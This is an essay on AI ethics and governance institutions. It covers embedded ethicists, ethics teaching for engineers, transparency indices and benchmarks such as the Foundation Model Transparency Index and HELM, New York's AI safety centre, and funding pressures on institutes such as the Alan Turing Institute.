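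The group started with a philosophical question about who is responsible for what a robot does. The lawyers pointed to a more urgent problem. If the robot hurt someone, investigators would need to reconstruct what had happened, so the engineers proposed a data recorder. Focus groups led by the social scientists then convinced the team that nurses and patients should also be able to understand the recording, so the team added a tool that displays the incident visually. The engineers, lawyers, ethicists and social scientists published the design together in 2023, so outsiders can examine it.

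This is stronger evidence than a survey in which engineers say they found the ethicist useful. But it is still only one device, a recorder that helps explain accidents after they happen. Breuer and colleagues also report that the influence was greatest on engineers in the joint project. That is encouraging about the value of close contact, but less so about whether the influence will spread through a large laboratory.

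### Bringing in companies and citizens

An embedded ethicist can tell an engineer that a hospital should not use spending as a measure of need, but the hospital may want to use it. The Dutch ELSA (ethical, legal and social aspects) Labs try to include such organisations in the project. Mondai's *ELSA-lab DEFENCE* lists the conditions for a lab, which include active participation by researchers, companies, public bodies, and citizens or their organisations. All four groups are supposed to help manage the work, and the lab has to pass on its solutions to society.

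The Dutch research council and the Netherlands AI Coalition, an alliance of companies, public bodies and universities, set up a funding call for ELSA Labs. The coalition's *ELSA Labs magazine 2024* (2024) describes labs working on topics including media and democracy, defence, food and public safety. Another lab, for the technical industry, received €2.4 million in 2025.

*ELSA Labs for responsible AI* argues for this design on the grounds that some approaches change a technology but overlook who holds power, while others produce good discussions that never influence the technology. A lab that included a hospital, a software company and patients might do better on both counts. The patients could ask why the program predicted cost, and the hospital could change its order.

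So far it is easier to find out who took part in these labs than what they changed. Pixelfarming Robotics, a Dutch maker of farm robots, held a workshop with an ELSA Lab and Wageningen Research. The company's summary, *Ethical and legal challenges of AI in agricultural robots* (2025), lists transparency, liability, AI legislation and privacy as topics. Discussing liability may well lead to a safer robot, but the discussion alone doesn't show that it did. The magazine does cover outcomes and lessons learned, but it is the programme's own account. A better test would be to compare a product's specification before and after the lab's work and ask the company why it made any changes.

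The labs' purposes may also conflict. Pixelfarming wanted its workshop to improve both the acceptance of farm robots and their responsible development. In the University of Groningen's *‘Our challenge is to de-risk the use of AI in Dutch industry’* (2025), researchers connect the technical industry lab to the slow uptake of AI among Dutch firms. Helping firms use AI safely is a legitimate aim, but partners who joined to speed up adoption have little reason to conclude that a particular use should not go ahead. Breuer and colleagues saw a related problem in Munich, where engineers showed care workers reassuring videos about robots and then asked for feedback. This left the care workers little room to say what kind of robot they needed, or whether they needed one.

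### Ten years in the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, offers a much larger test. It combined neuroscience with computing, including brain simulation and robotics. According to *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*, it had more than 100 partner organisations and a core budget of over €400 million. EBRAINS (2022), the research infrastructure that grew out of the project, puts the share for ethical and societal work at 3% to 5% of the overall budget. That would be roughly €12 million to €20 million on the core budget alone.

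The money paid for a substantial organisation. *Beyond Research Ethics* describes a structure of 12 subprojects, one of which dealt with ethics and society. Its four parts covered foresight, philosophy, public engagement, and help for project members with ethical matters, and its task was to bring responsible research and innovation to the entire project. The project also had an independent Ethics Advisory Board, and the ethics staff helped develop standard operating procedures. Unlike most embedded ethicists, they had stable funding, formal channels, and ten years to do the work.

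The programme's social scientists had much less of the daily contact that helped in Munich, since most of the scientists worked in other subprojects and often in other countries. According to Breuer and colleagues, three of the social scientists reported in 2018 that they had found it hard to build trust with technical researchers and to find mechanisms that would influence the project's direction.

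The project's clearest change of direction in those years came from a protest by neuroscientists rather than from its ethics programme. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter criticising the project's science and management, and threatened to boycott it. After a public dispute, the project reformed its leadership and clarified its scientific aims. The critics had leverage that the ethics programme lacked, because the project needed neuroscientists' cooperation and its funders were paying attention.

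*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, is an independent five-member expert panel's assessment of the whole project for the European Commission. Its main conclusion, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, was that the project had significantly advanced neuroscience. This does not show whether the ethics programme improved many decisions or whether the scientists mostly ignored it. To find out, an evaluator would need to pick some technical decisions and trace who had influenced them.

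The programme produced resources that others can use, including a toolkit for responsible innovation. It may also have prevented problems without leaving evidence that it did. Still, after ten years and many millions of euros, there is no well-known example of a redesigned system. This is a reason for caution, because funding and a formal place in the organisation do not seem to be enough to get systems redesigned.

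### Capture, power and cost

Critics have long worried that embedded researchers will come to see a project as their hosts do. The researchers need the engineers' goodwill to get into meetings, write papers with them, and may depend on them for a salary. *'We have opened a can of worms'* (2024) also describes the opposite danger, in which social scientists take the moral high ground and stay detached from the work. The paper draws on about eight months spent with British data scientists who were building a tool to help people moderate online misinformation. The study ran independently of the technical project's deadlines and deliverables, which protected the researchers from becoming unpaid project staff but also meant that the data scientists could have finished on time without them.

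The Munich robotics case provides mixed evidence on capture. The embedded team had its own grant and paid two of the robotics researchers from it, which reversed the usual dependence. Its social scientists published a criticism of how their hosts dealt with care workers, so they had clearly not lost their independence. But their later joint study accepted the initiative's framing of the problem. It asked how to design humanoid service robots more responsibly, not whether a nursing home would do better to spend the money on nurses. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, which comes from ethicists embedded in a cancer project, acknowledges the risk that an ethicist who works so close to the research will leave more fundamental questions alone, such as the growing influence of large technology companies on health care.

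Capture therefore seems to affect which questions people ask more than whether they criticise at all. Independent funding helps people to criticise a project. To widen the range of questions asked, an institute also needs outsiders, such as the philosophers at Oxford, who have no reason to assume that the project should continue.

The objection about power is harder to answer. No project described here stopped because an embedded researcher objected. An engineer who liked the spending label could have agreed that the researcher's point was interesting and still trained the model on that label. Embedded researchers have to rely on persuasion, which is least likely to work when a change would be expensive.

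Giving the embedded researcher a veto could make scientists less open with her, and her usefulness depends on that openness. People tell a colleague about a doubtful dataset more readily than they tell an inspector. Fisher and Guston report that some scientists were at first reluctant to talk because they expected "ethics" to mean somebody enforcing unhelpful rules, but relaxed when this did not happen. A veto might also lead engineers to hand over their own responsibility. Willem and colleagues found that technical partners often wanted the embedded researcher to act as an external ethics board and judge their research for them.

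It seems better to separate the embedded researcher's role from that of a review panel like Stanford's. The embedded researcher could help the team log important decisions in the four-part STIR format, and the team could send the log to the funder with its annual report. The panel would see which alternatives the team had considered and whether it had kept its commitments. The panel would hold the power, and the embedded researcher would not have to report on the team. A careful team could still write a flattering log, and no institute seems to have tested this combination.

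The relative cost of adding an ethicist or social scientist depends mostly on the size of the team. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project, but admit that many projects cannot afford it. If everyone earned the same, one extra person would add 20% to the staff costs of a five-person laboratory but only 4% to those of a team of 25. A Stanford HAI seed grant of up to $75,000 would not pay for a full-time researcher for a year. The Munich robotics project far exceeded the recommended minimum, with between four and eight junior researchers, including its engineers, alongside an initiative with 19.

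Small projects can save money by inviting a STIR visitor for 12 weeks, around the time they choose their data and labels, or by sharing an ethicist with other projects. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* gives the example of the Center for Neurotechnology in the United States, which included an ethics team in its research for ten years. Sharing reduces contact, however, sometimes greatly, as in the Human Brain Project. Embedding can also be hard on the researchers themselves. The junior members of the Munich team found joint work harder to fit in as their doctorates advanced, because their own disciplines did not fully reward it.

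Many developers appear to want help from ethicists. In focus groups for *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (January 2026), developers suggested adding bioethicists to research teams. Even on the present evidence, one well-informed ethicist seems worth paying for on a medical project whose team has not yet finalized its labels, since a single mistake could affect thousands of patients. The case for adding an ethicist to every AI project is much weaker.

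### Teaching engineers to notice

Most teams will never have an ethicist, so universities also try to teach engineers to notice such problems. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, launched in 2017, philosophers prepare short ethics modules for ordinary computer science courses, so that students consider a moral question as they learn the technique that raises it. A machine learning class, for example, might discuss the choice of a label. Supporters argue that the computer science timetable has little room for separate ethics courses, and that students learn more when they encounter ethics repeatedly.

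According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), Harvard's programme has helped Stanford, Toronto, the Technion in Israel and Nebraska–Lincoln start programmes in responsible computing. Stanford HAI hosted a conference on teaching responsible computing, where Barbara Grosz, a co-founder of Harvard's programme, described lessons from the programme.

The first results were about whether students liked the programme. In the pilot surveys in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), over 80% of students in every course agreed that the ethics session had been interesting. In all but two classes, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later courses. Five years later, Lattman reported in Harvard's student newspaper, in *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, that few students took the programme seriously and that many found it "funny-bad". The article was based on conversations, so we can't tell from it how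 common that view was. The surveys are limited too, because students' interest right after a class doesn't show whether it changed how they reason.

Northeastern University in Boston has run similar modules since 2019 and studied their effects on students. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports a positive effect on moral attitudes, and students also felt better prepared for ethical questions at work. These findings go beyond whether students enjoyed the class. However, students who have just had an ethics lesson know which answers their teachers hope for, and feeling prepared does not show that they can handle ethical questions well. The paper describes the study as an early step.

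*Psychological Measurement Of Technology Ethics Education Using The REGAIN Empirical Framework* (2025) compared students who had completed a technology ethics course at an American research university with a control condition. The ethics students were more aware of the harm a technology might do and used different reasoning strategies. They also reported stronger intentions to seek out diverse perspectives and to put society's goals before their own as developers. The study draws no conclusion about cause, and students who choose an ethics course may have cared more about the subject to begin with. It also tested a course, which gives students far more time than a module in another class.

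Neither Harvard nor Stanford appears to have published a controlled test of whether its modules improve students' reasoning. Comparing students before and after their degree could understate the modules' effect. Lange and colleagues cite research by the sociologist Erin Cech, who found that engineering students' concern for public welfare declined during their education. If that also holds in computer science, a module that kept students' concern steady would be a success, but showing this would require a comparison group.

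The large introductory courses would make a good experiment possible. A university could randomly assign some class sections to receive the modules. A year later, it could give all the students an ordinary programming assignment that doesn't mention ethics and in which medical spending is the most convenient label, then count how many students question using that label.

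## Measuring AI systems and advising governments

An ethicist who persuades a team to use a better label improves one program, while a published test can affect programs that her institute had no part in building. The test also gives a government something specific to require.

The study of the hospital program is an example, although individual researchers, not an institute, carried it out. Obermeyer and colleagues turned "fairness", which was too vague for a regulator to enforce, into something they could test: patients with the same score should be equally ill, whatever their race. They measured the gap and told the manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%. In 2024 the federal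 health department issued a rule that required health-care providers to look for discrimination by such tools and try to reduce it. Many people had pressed for such a rule, so the study was at most one of its causes.

The route from measuring AI systems to informing government rules has six steps: define a property, build a test, score systems, publish the scores, draw a response from companies, and inform a rule. Institutes often describe their influence as if defining a property were enough to inform a rule.

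### What technical AI governance covers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines *technical AI governance* as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can help governments identify where they need to act. For example, tracking progress in video generation helps officials predict the risk from deepfakes. Technical work can also help officials compare possible measures, or give them the tools to enforce existing rules.

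Technical governance has a different aim from technical safety research. For example, training a model to refuse requests for help with poisons is safety research, while working out how an outside auditor could confirm the refusals without seeing inside the model is technical governance. The same person may well do both.

The paper sorts the field by six capacities that governance needs. Applied to the hospital program, they look like this:

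| Capacity | What somebody has to be able to do | In the hospital program |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluate a system and its effects | Compare how ill Black and White patients with the same score are |
| Access | Obtain the system or the relevant data | Get the scores and the medical records |
| Verification | Check what a developer claims | Confirm that hospitals are using the version with the new label |
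| Security | Protect the system from theft and tampering | Keep outsiders from altering scores or copying records |
| Operationalisation | Turn a law or principle into a concrete requirement | Decide how large a gap in illness counts as discrimination |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Follow development and use across the field | Find out how many hospitals use such software |

Obermeyer and colleagues succeeded largely because they had access to data that few outsiders can get.

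Policymakers sometimes endorse a measure before the tools for it are ready. Several governments have promoted watermarks, hidden signals that let software recognise AI-generated content, but Reuel and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods will achieve what those governments want. They also warn against technical fixes for problems that are partly about values. Some of the tools could do harm. Hardware that lets a government see who is training a very large model might also let it spy on people who use the same chips for ordinary work.

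### Scoring companies on transparency

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the part of HAI that released Alpaca, has tried to take one property, transparency, through all six steps. A foundation model is a large model, like those behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many uses. The center's researchers and colleagues at MIT and Princeton publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about these models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper that introduced it, says the index is meant to bring data to a muddled debate and encourage companies to share more. The team therefore wants the scores to rise, which is a reason to look closely at how it awards them.

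"Transparency" is a vague term, so the team divided it into 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Each indicator is worth one point and comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer.

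For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to report on every indicator, and seven agreed. The team used public sources to compile reports for six others that it thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. It also had an AI agent search the same sources. On average, the agent missed information on 8 indicators per company that people had found, and found information on 13 that people had missed. People still had to discard the irrelevant information it returned. The agent ran on a model from Anthropic, one of the companies in the Index.

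Two team members then separately scored all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. That is good agreement, though two people awarding points at random at about the same rate would have agreed more than half the time.

Every company then received its draft scores and had a week to give a first response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average. This right of reply catches mistakes and gives companies a reason to publish information they had kept private. It also means the score partly measures how much time a company is willing to spend on the Index. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, but the gap was much smaller on six indicators that depended on public material,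 where they scored 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Who supplied the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The Index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six |

Much of the drop from 58 to 41, which HAI announced under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, comes from a change in the companies covered. The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points, from 55 to 49. Some high scorers from 2024 were missing in 2025, and the four newcomers scored between 14 and 32.

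Even the six points are hard to interpret, because the team rewrote the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some companies' scores also changed much more than the average did. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18.

### Whether companies disclose more

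The best evidence that the Index changes behaviour comes from 2024. Fourteen of the 19 companies the team approached wrote reports, and on average each made new information public on 16.6 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Because the companies wrote these reports for the Index, much of the new information would probably have stayed private otherwise. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the Index, together with other interventions, improves transparency.

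The next edition makes that harder to believe. The share of companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies also stopped disclosing information, which stricter scoring cannot explain. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but in 2025 it gave no figure for its newer model. OpenAI had previously named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider but no longer named one. Meta had previously given the type and number of its chips but now gave only the type.

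Disclosure about security did improve somewhat. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they kept their commitment to protect their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index described such measures, in some cases because the Index team had asked.

Google explained many of its refusals to disclose information, arguing, for example, that details of its training data could help somebody corrupt that data and that computing figures could help rivals copy its methods. These worries are plausible, but IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into its model. It disclosed a cost of about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. IBM sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and its model is small. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the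 models that probably took the most to train. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises transparency, and less on industry-wide incentives. An index therefore seems to put little pressure on companies that do not already want to be open, though it can help those that do.

### From scores to laws

Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the 2023 Index into the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and into a bill in the US Congress. This is the team's own account. The Index did not start the idea in Europe, because the European Parliament voted in June 2023, four months before the first Index appeared, to make developers publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The Index could still have influenced the final negotiations that autumn.

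A clearer link is Rishi Bommasani, who co-leads the Index and was one of 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act. The law has also influenced the Index, whose team aligned its 2025 questions about training data with the EU's official template. If scores on those questions rise in the next edition, the law will probably deserve more credit than the Index, because companies can ignore a score but must comply with the law.

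Influence is better documented in California. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of HAI was one of the group's three leaders, and Bommasani helped write its report. The report, published in June 2025, cited the Index's findings as evidence that developers reveal too little, and recommended more disclosure and whistleblower protections. Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act that September, and his office presented it as a response to the report. This statement from the government is much stronger evidence of influence than an institute's list of its own achievements. It is still impossible to say how much the scores added to the reputation of the people who cited them.

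### HELM, the AI Index and AI100

The Transparency Index covers what companies disclose. To test how models behave, Percy Liang and colleagues at the same Stanford center introduced HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, in 2022. Developers had been testing their models on different tasks, so the average model had results for only 18% of HELM's core tasks. The team ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised that average to 96%. It also measured up to seven qualities on each task, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity, so a buyer could see when a more accurate model was also more biased.

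AIR-Bench 2024, a later test that the center hosts on HELM, is instead based on 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Its developers identified 314 kinds of risk in these documents and wrote prompts for each. This gives officials something close to a compliance test, although a model might refuse every prompt and still answer a differently worded one. Published tests also become less useful when their questions get into training data. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

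Stanford HAI's annual AI Index mostly collects other people's numbers. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) has nine chapters, on subjects from technical performance to public opinion, and aims to give policymakers and others unbiased, carefully vetted data. This saves officials a lot of work, but it also lends authority to weak figures. The report counts a record 362 AI incidents in 2025, compared with 233 for 2024 in the previous edition. The count depends on what people report, so it would rise if more people used AI or more journalists looked for failures. Legislators could easily mistake the 55% increase for an equal rise in harm. The number of incidents per use would be more informative, but usage is one of the subjects companies disclose least about.

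The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), also based at Stanford, is a longitudinal study (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). A panel of experts writes a report about every five years, and the third appeared in November 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), it finds that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that the public has had little say. A benchmark could not have produced the second finding, which may be the more useful one for a government. The report also concludes that scaling, or building ever larger models, is reaching its limits, although models improved quickly throughout 2026.

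### Advice given directly

HAI also advises governments in ways that don't rely on scores. In 2019 its founders, Li and Etchemendy, called for a national resource to give academic researchers the computing power and data that only large companies could afford. More than 20 universities joined HAI's call in 2020, and a law that took effect in January 2021 ordered a task force to plan the resource. The task force, which included Li, proposed a National AI Research Resource in January 2023, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years.

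The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the resource in January 2024, relying heavily on computing time donated by technology companies. In 2025 it invited bids to run a longer-term operations centre, but a bill to make the resource permanent, first introduced in 2023, had not passed by the end of 2025. HAI can fairly claim an early part in this, though a national commission on AI and security recommended much the same thing. The universities that asked for the resource, including Stanford, would also be among its main users, so officials had reason to want a second opinion. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, which study technology's social effects, objected in 2021 that the plan could strengthen the large cloud companies it was supposed to offset.

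Since 2022, HAI has also run a short summer course on AI for congressional staff from both parties. These aides write hearing questions and draft bills, often with little technical training. Company lobbyists are usually willing to teach them, and an academic course is a sensible alternative. Attendance figures show that aides find the course worth their time, but its effect is nearly impossible to trace, and HAI does not seem to have published a study of what aides do differently afterwards.

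### The New York centre

New York is trying to connect measurement to law more directly. On 10 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," she said (*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, 2026).

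The centre brings together more than 80 scientists, who stay at their home institutions around the state. Its interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who leads research at Columbia. The centre is similar in form to Stanford's hub.

The governor's office assigned the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research to test frontier AI systems, the most advanced models, independently of their makers. According to Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, the centre will also study how the systems work, train safety experts and explore the use of AI in science. It will examine questions such as whether people can manipulate a system, and whether the system can compromise their privacy or produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*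 (2026). The centre is also supposed to develop measurements and standards for policymakers.

Its computing power will come from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private initiative. According to SUNY, the founding members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state and city university systems. In early 2026, Hochul proposed expanding Empire AI to 11 times its former scale. Researchers can use such a machine to run an open-weight model, examine its internals and retrain it. They can do this with a closed model only if its owner shares the weights. Otherwise, they will have to test the model from outside, as customers do, or negotiate for internal access, which some companies now give to selected outside assessors.

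Donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded Bloomberg and chairs Empire AI's board, gave $30 million, and SUNY added $25 million for research. The state also provides operating and capital support. SUNY calls the centre the first independent AI research centre at any American public university. Whether that is true depends on what "independent" means, since other public universities, including Maryland, already had AI institutes. The centre appears to be independent of the companies whose models it will test, but it is less independent of the state, which helps to pay for it and will use its findings.

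The law is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose main duties begin in January 2027. Large developers of frontier models must register with the state, publish their safety frameworks and information about their models, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new state office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) is setting up the register, and the centre will work with it at the state's request. The office needs the help because it made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

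The centre's remit fits the Act well. Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* reports that the centre will evaluate companies' safety frameworks as well as their systems. If a developer's framework promises to hold back any model that gives real help with biological weapons, DIGIT can check that the document exists. The centre's scientists could then work out what counts as real help, build a test for it and report whether the released model passes. Hochul has also said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", which would need to be tested.

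Nothing announced appears to give the centre a legal right to examine a model before release. Without one, it would usually discover broken promises only after the public had started using the model. Such findings would still be useful to DIGIT, and most states cannot produce them.

The centre plans to recruit in fields including the mathematics of AI, formal verification (proving that a program meets its specification), AI agents, hardware security and biosecurity. Its published list does not include law, economics or sociology. Wing has stressed protecting society as well as individuals (Keswani, 2026, *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*). But a centre without social scientists would probably be better at finding a security hole than at noticing that a hospital had chosen the wrong label.

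### What a score leaves out

Critics of measurement object that people work on what they can count and neglect the rest. The hospital program is a good example. The Society of Actuaries judged such algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. That measure was easy to apply, but it rewarded developers for choosing to predict cost, the choice that caused the harm.

The Transparency Index has a milder version of the problem. All indicators count equally, so a company gets the same credit for publishing its terms of use as for testing a model's risks and reporting the results at release. All 13 companies published their terms of use, but only four reported risk tests at release. Twelve published tests of their models' abilities, which help to sell the models. A company can also earn a point for stating the level of risk it considers unacceptable, even if that level is very high. A company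 could therefore get a perfect score by letting outsiders see what it does, even if it behaves badly.

The team also cannot count what companies don't disclose to anyone. On average, companies earned only 29% of the points for disclosing their models' impact, meaning who uses the models and in which products. A government that relied on the available numbers would know a good deal about usage policies but little about the people the models affected.

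The usual defense of an imperfect measure is that the alternative is often the company's own description of itself. I find no reason in the Index's record to reject that defense, but it holds only if somebody keeps correcting the measure.

In the first two editions of the Index, a company could earn a point for describing a language model as capable of "text generation". For the 2025 edition, the Index team asks which abilities the developer deliberately trained for. Such corrections make the scores more meaningful but harder to compare from year to year. The team could make comparison easier by keeping perhaps 30 indicators fixed for several editions and revising the others freely.

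## Funding, computing power and access to models

To test AI models, institutes need computing power, access to the models, and money to pay the people who keep the tests up to date. They depend on governments, donors and companies for all three. A funder can change what an institute studies by paying for different work, without objecting to any finding.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute in London is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. It began in 2015 with a wide remit that included environmental sustainability, health, defence and security, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). It also built a public policy programme and an ethics team. In 2019 the ethics team wrote a guide to AI ethics and safety that the British government adopted as part of its advice to public bodies.

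The institute was in difficulty before any minister intervened. In 2024 a panel commissioned by its main public funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, found disagreement about what the institute was for. Research Live (2024) reports that the panel wanted future core funding to depend on reform. The panel asked for a new governance structure, a clearer account of the institute's activities and expected results, a plan for carrying them out, and a five-year financial plan. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the research councils, agreed a five-year package of £100 million the same year.

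In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, the chair of the Alan Turing Institute. He wanted a programme built around defence, national security and "sovereign" capabilities, meaning AI that Britain can develop and control itself. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as writing that the institute's other work "would need to be reoriented". Employees had already alleged that he threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. In August Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to step up the defence work. They also promised to continue work on health and the environment where it served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders.

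Innes stepped down in September. The following month the institute announced a smaller programme, and 78 projects that did not fit it were closed, spun out or completed. The new programme included a mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks. According to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025), the institute kept environmental forecasting as a capability that Britain should have for itself.

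UKRI, the institute's funder, published its own review in April 2026. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recognised clear evidence of scientific excellence but called strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The review panel recommended that the institute adopt a single mission focused on national resilience, security and defence, and bring back outside scientific advice, which suggests that nobody independent had been checking the quality of its choices. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* reports that Gurr left at about the same time to chair the competition regulator and a new chief executive, George Williamson, was due to start in May. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive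 progress".

### What happened to ethics and policy

The direction of change in the ethics and policy work is clearer than how much of it survived. The figure of 78 includes both projects the institute stopped and projects that had finished, and there seems to be no public breakdown by subject. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the research ending included work on online safety, housing and health inequality.

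At a staff meeting after Innes resigned, the institute's leaders allegedly said that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. They reportedly said first that health and environment work might continue on non-government money, and later that the institute had to focus on the government's priorities. Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* relies on unnamed accounts of the meeting.

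Some policy research remained. The institute planned to build on existing work, including its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which studies policy as well as technology. The work at greatest risk was probably research on how AI affects people's access to housing, health care and other services, which is where someone would look for a fault like the hospital program's.

### Focus and defence

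UKRI and the government have a reasonable case. The package is worth about £20 million a year, and Kyle asked for research that industry and individual universities could not or would not do. A broad collection of projects is hard to defend on that test, because universities can do much of it themselves. The science minister, Lord Vallance, said in answer to a parliamentary question that the institute had made progress but still needed to move from a broad portfolio to a more focused model (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went further and wanted the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up" (UKTN, *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank*, 2025). Some of the institute's staff also complained to the charity regulator that its leaders had misused public money and failed to deliver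 on the mission.

The critics are mostly concerned about independence. Ministers still called the institute independent while expecting it to follow their direction, and staff feared that research ministers had not asked for was at risk.

The demand that the institute narrow its focus is separate from the demand that it work on defence, though the dispute tends to conflate them. The four reforms reported from the 2024 panel concern governance, plans and money, and none requires defence work. The institute could have answered the complaint about breadth by concentrating on AI in public services, for example, but ministers chose defence. Although an elected government is entitled to set priorities for public money, an institute that a minister can redirect by letter is badly placed to study how that government uses AI.

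The review's two criticisms should also be weighted differently. "Strategic alignment" partly measures whether an institute does what its funder wants, so a low score could mean poor planning or a different view of what matters. Value for money is a fairer test, provided UKRI and the institute agree to count useful findings that no minister requested.

### American federal money

The US government has kept funding AI research while withdrawing support for some research on its social effects. The National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled more than 1,500 grants in the spring of 2025. In April of that year, it announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation if the results could be used to restrict protected speech, and that efforts to broaden participation in science must not favour some groups over others. The White House proposed cutting the NSF's 2026 budget by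 more than half, but Congress settled on a cut of about 3%.

In July 2025, after the cancellations and before the budget deal, the NSF announced $100 million for five AI institutes, with Capital One and Intel among the partners. An institute's funding risk therefore depends a good deal on its subject.

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is vulnerable to changes in what the NSF will support. In 2023, the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology awarded it $20 million over five years. The University of Maryland leads the institute, with partners that include George Washington University and Morgan State University. Its researchers try to involve affected communities, including marginalised ones, in the design of AI. Whether TRAILS itself has lost funding is unclear. Even if it has not, it will need new funding by 2028, and its founding theme is close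 to subjects that the NSF has become reluctant to support.

Researchers can partly adapt by changing how they describe their work. For example, a team could present the hospital study as research on accuracy. This would be harder for a study of who benefits from a program that works as intended.

### Gifts and corporate members

Private money can protect an institute from a change of minister, but it creates other dependencies. In 2019, Stephen Schwarzman gave Oxford £150 million for a humanities centre that would also house the Institute for Ethics in AI. The university says the institute was announced that June, after the donation. Oxford does not appear to have published the gift agreement. Schwarzman has a financial interest in the growth of AI because his firm, Blackstone, is a very large investor in data centres. No public evidence suggests that he has tried to influence the institute's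 philosophers.

Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years to start an ethics institute in 2019. The company and the university said the money came without conditions. The German press later reported that, under the contract, Facebook paid in yearly instalments and could decide after the first whether to continue, and that replacing the founding director, Christoph Lütge, required its approval. If the reports are right, the director had a reason to hesitate over research critical of Facebook even if the company never forbade it, because the institute needed the next instalment. A single payment in advance, or an endowment, would have removed that reason without increasing the total cost.

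Stanford HAI takes money from many companies through an affiliate programme, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. Stanford HAI says in its 2024–25 annual report that it funded more than 50 new research projects through the programme, benefiting more than 40 professors. The subjects include user experience, financial technology, insurance and marketing. One paper supported by the programme is about statistical arbitrage, a trading strategy. Another proposes a way for decentralised organisations to govern their use of AI.

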